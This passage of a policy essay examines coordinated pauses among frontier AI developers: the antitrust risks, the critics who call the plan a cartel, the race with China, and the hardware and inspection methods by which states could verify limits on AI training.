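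*Coordinated Pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, describes how such a pause might work. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses work on it and notifies the others, who pause work on similar models. They resume after the problem has been investigated and the models meet agreed safety thresholds. The paper sets out four versions, and Felstead assesses the legal risk of the first three.

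| Version | Why a company would pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure | Low, since nobody has agreed to anything |
| Joint agreement | Its contract with the other developers | High; a court might condemn it per se |
| Shared auditor | Its separate contract with an auditor that tests everyone | Lower than a joint agreement, but one company's failed test still halts another's work |
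| Legal duty | The law | Largely disappears, since obeying a law isn't a conspiracy |

The features that make a pause credible also make it dangerous under antitrust law. A duty to notify rivals, a way to verify that they have stopped, and a penalty for cheating are good evidence that an agreement exists. Arguing that the pause is for safety may not help. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's claim that competitive bidding would endanger the public, calling it "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

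A court might treat catastrophic risks differently, but a developer's lawyers have to consider the cost of a lawsuit. Private plaintiffs can claim three times their damages, and state attorneys general can sue even if the federal government decides not to. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) worries that fear of scrutiny also discourages milder cooperation, such as joint safety testing and information sharing.

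Altman replied to Amodei that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption or a new law to begin. He is right about anything a company does alone, such as admitting evaluators. The companies can also jointly ask Congress for a law, because courts have long protected such lobbying from antitrust claims. The exemption matters for a promise like "we will stop if you do", which is the kind the payoff table shows is needed.

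Governments could reduce the risk without exempting the industry. In an earlier article for Lawfare, Felstead proposed that the Justice Department and the FTC state in guidance that they would judge good-faith safety cooperation under the rule of reason. The agencies have since opened a public inquiry into guidance on collaboration between competitors. But guidance wouldn't bind private plaintiffs, so a company that wanted certainty would still need legislation from Congress.

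Critics suspect the leading companies want a cartel. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) argues that Anthropic accepted evaluators and then asked governments to impose them on its competitors, a classic way to raise rivals' costs. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* warns that heavy rules would crush newcomers. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) grants that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when it proposed a slowdown.

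The critics are right that a slowdown would suit a company in the lead, which could keep its position with less effort. That doesn't mean the danger is invented, and their evidence mostly concerns Amodei's motives. Whether an agreement protects the public or the companies depends more on its terms than on his motives. If three companies privately decided how fast to improve their products, they would have an effective cartel. An agreement would serve that purpose poorly if it delayed only models that fail a published test, left prices alone and let a public agency decide when the delay ends. Amodei's proposed law is closer to this second kind, because it would exempt smaller companies and let a qualified agency set the thresholds.

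### Rivals that no American agreement would bind

A pause among American developers would not stop Chinese developers. Anthropic warned in June that a slowdown "could leave everyone less safe" if it let the least cautious developers catch up. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese state newspaper Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to preserve American dominance.

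Competition from rivals limits how long developers can pause, but it doesn't rule out a pause. If American developers are four months ahead of everyone outside the agreement, stopping completely would erase their lead in four months, and continuing at half speed would erase it in eight. A two-month pause to fix a specific fault would leave them ahead. These figures assume that the followers would keep up their pace on their own. Some of them learn from the leaders' models, so they might slow down too.

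Amodei wants the United States to negotiate with China while keeping its export controls on chips. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes a tension between these aims, drawing on a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that models a race between two powers. In one of the model's four outcomes, each side would like to pause but fears that the other won't. In another, the leader pauses while the laggard sprints to catch up. In the model, the laggard stops sprinting if it comes to see a catastrophe as worse, but not if it has fewer chips. By that reasoning, showing Chinese officials evidence of incidents such as the Hugging Face attack could do more to bring about an agreement than tighter controls. But the controls may still gain time if there is no agreement.

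So far, the two governments have taken only a small step. In his second essay, Amodei welcomed the White House's move to set up a line to China for reporting AI incidents. The line might prevent a misunderstanding during an emergency, but it doesn't limit what either country may build.

### How distrustful states could check each other

The Chinese and American governments wouldn't trust each other's auditors to vouch for AI developers. China wouldn't accept METR's word about Anthropic, for example. They would need evidence that both could observe. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys ways to verify compliance by states that may be trying hard to cheat. Most of these methods involve the specialized chips that developers use to train AI, because few companies can make them and a large training run needs thousands.

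Inspectors first have to know where the chips are. They could visit data centers, count the chips and install cameras, which requires no new technology. Alternatively, a chip could prove its location by answering signals from servers around the world. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within about 1,500 kilometers of the server. The chip signs its replies with a secret key, and anyone who extracts the key can make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

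Inspectors must next establish that the chips aren't carrying out a forbidden training run. In "compute accounting", a data center keeps a register of what its chips have done, and inspectors rerun samples of the work to check it. Suppose an agreement bans training runs of more than 2 million chip-hours. A center with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can confirm what it did with 6.5 million of them, the remaining 0.7 million aren't enough for a forbidden run. But three such centers working together would have 2.1 million unconfirmed chip-hours, which is enough. As developers get better at spreading a run across many sites, inspectors have to watch more sites.

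Repeating the work would reveal a developer's secrets to whoever repeats it, so both sides would need a data center that neither could spy on. Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order". Measuring power consumption is less intrusive, but a determined state could probably disguise one kind of work as another.

They are more optimistic about limiting the connections between chips. Chips that train a model together must exchange huge amounts of data, while chips that answer users' questions need to send out only text. Inspectors could let groups of 128 chips communicate freely but give each group a very narrow connection to the outside. The chips could then serve customers but could not contribute efficiently to a large training run. Some existing technology would need minor changes, and inspectors would need physical access.

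This partly answers an objection to Amodei's "speed limit" on AI that improves itself. He compares the limit to Cold War missile treaties, but The New Indian Express points out that satellites can count missiles, while a data center training a new model looks from outside like one answering users' questions. Inspectors who control the wiring could tell the difference. They still couldn't enforce a 14-day wait, because it depends on what researchers use a model for, which only internal records or staff could reveal.

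States may also want to test each other's models. Sealed computing could help protect both sides' secrets, although Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could resist a well-equipped government. Interviews and whistleblower programs are much simpler. They have worked in other fields and can reveal almost any kind of violation if staff can speak without fear, which would be hard to ensure in an authoritarian state.

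### Limits built into the chips

Inspection reveals a breach only after it has begun. Chips could instead be designed to block prohibited uses, which would be a form of foreclosure. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, discusses a proposed design called a flexHEG. A second processor sits beside each AI chip inside a sealed enclosure. It monitors the AI chip and can prove to outsiders that the chip has followed certain rules. It can also enforce the rules, for instance by controlling which other chips the AI chip can connect to. If someone tampers with the enclosure, the device is supposed to disable itself.

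| Method | What it measures | What it can enforce | Readiness | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Number and location of declared chips | Nothing by itself | Possible now, with access | Hidden or smuggled chips |
| Location signals from chips | Rough location | Nothing by itself | Needs more secure chips | Someone extracts a chip's key |
| Compute accounting | What the chips have worked on | Nothing by itself | Needs research and a data center both sides trust | A run spread over many sites |
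| Narrow connections | Data flowing in and out of a group of chips | Makes large training runs inefficient | Probably needs only minor changes | Training methods that need less data exchange |
| FlexHEG | Each chip's activity | Can block forbidden work | Proposed; some components exist | Tampering, hidden flaws, or chips without the device |

Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. An internationally trusted version would take more than engineering, because each side would fear that the other had hidden a weakness in the design. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. They suggest that rival states could design the device together and justify every choice, or that each bloc could supply its own processor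 and the device would lock if the two disagreed. A second processor would raise the cost, perhaps from 5% to 10% of the chip's price.

Inspectors would also have to watch the factories. Aarne and Petrie propose taking apart about one finished device in a thousand. If a state had sabotaged 1,000 devices, this would catch at least one about 63% of the time. With 100 sabotaged devices, the chance would fall to about 10%. The method is a reasonable defense against secret training runs, which need a large number of chips, especially alongside other checks. It is a poor defense against theft, because a single compromised device may be enough to copy a powerful model out of the system.

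Chips already in use are another gap, because a country could stockpile ordinary chips before the agreement begins and train a forbidden model on them in a secret data center. The agreement would need a register of older chips and some help from intelligence agencies, as with nuclear weapons. Small numbers of unregistered chips would probably always go undetected, but Aarne and Petrie think this would matter little for the most powerful models, which need far more.

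A device that can block a dangerous training run can also block a legitimate one. If one government could change the device's rules by itself, it could switch off another country's AI industry during a dispute, so few countries would install the device on those terms. Aarne and Petrie consider requiring several approvers, or a large majority, to agree to any change. That protects countries from one another but makes the rules slow to correct. If a new training method made the rules useless, a country that benefited from the method could withhold its vote for an update.
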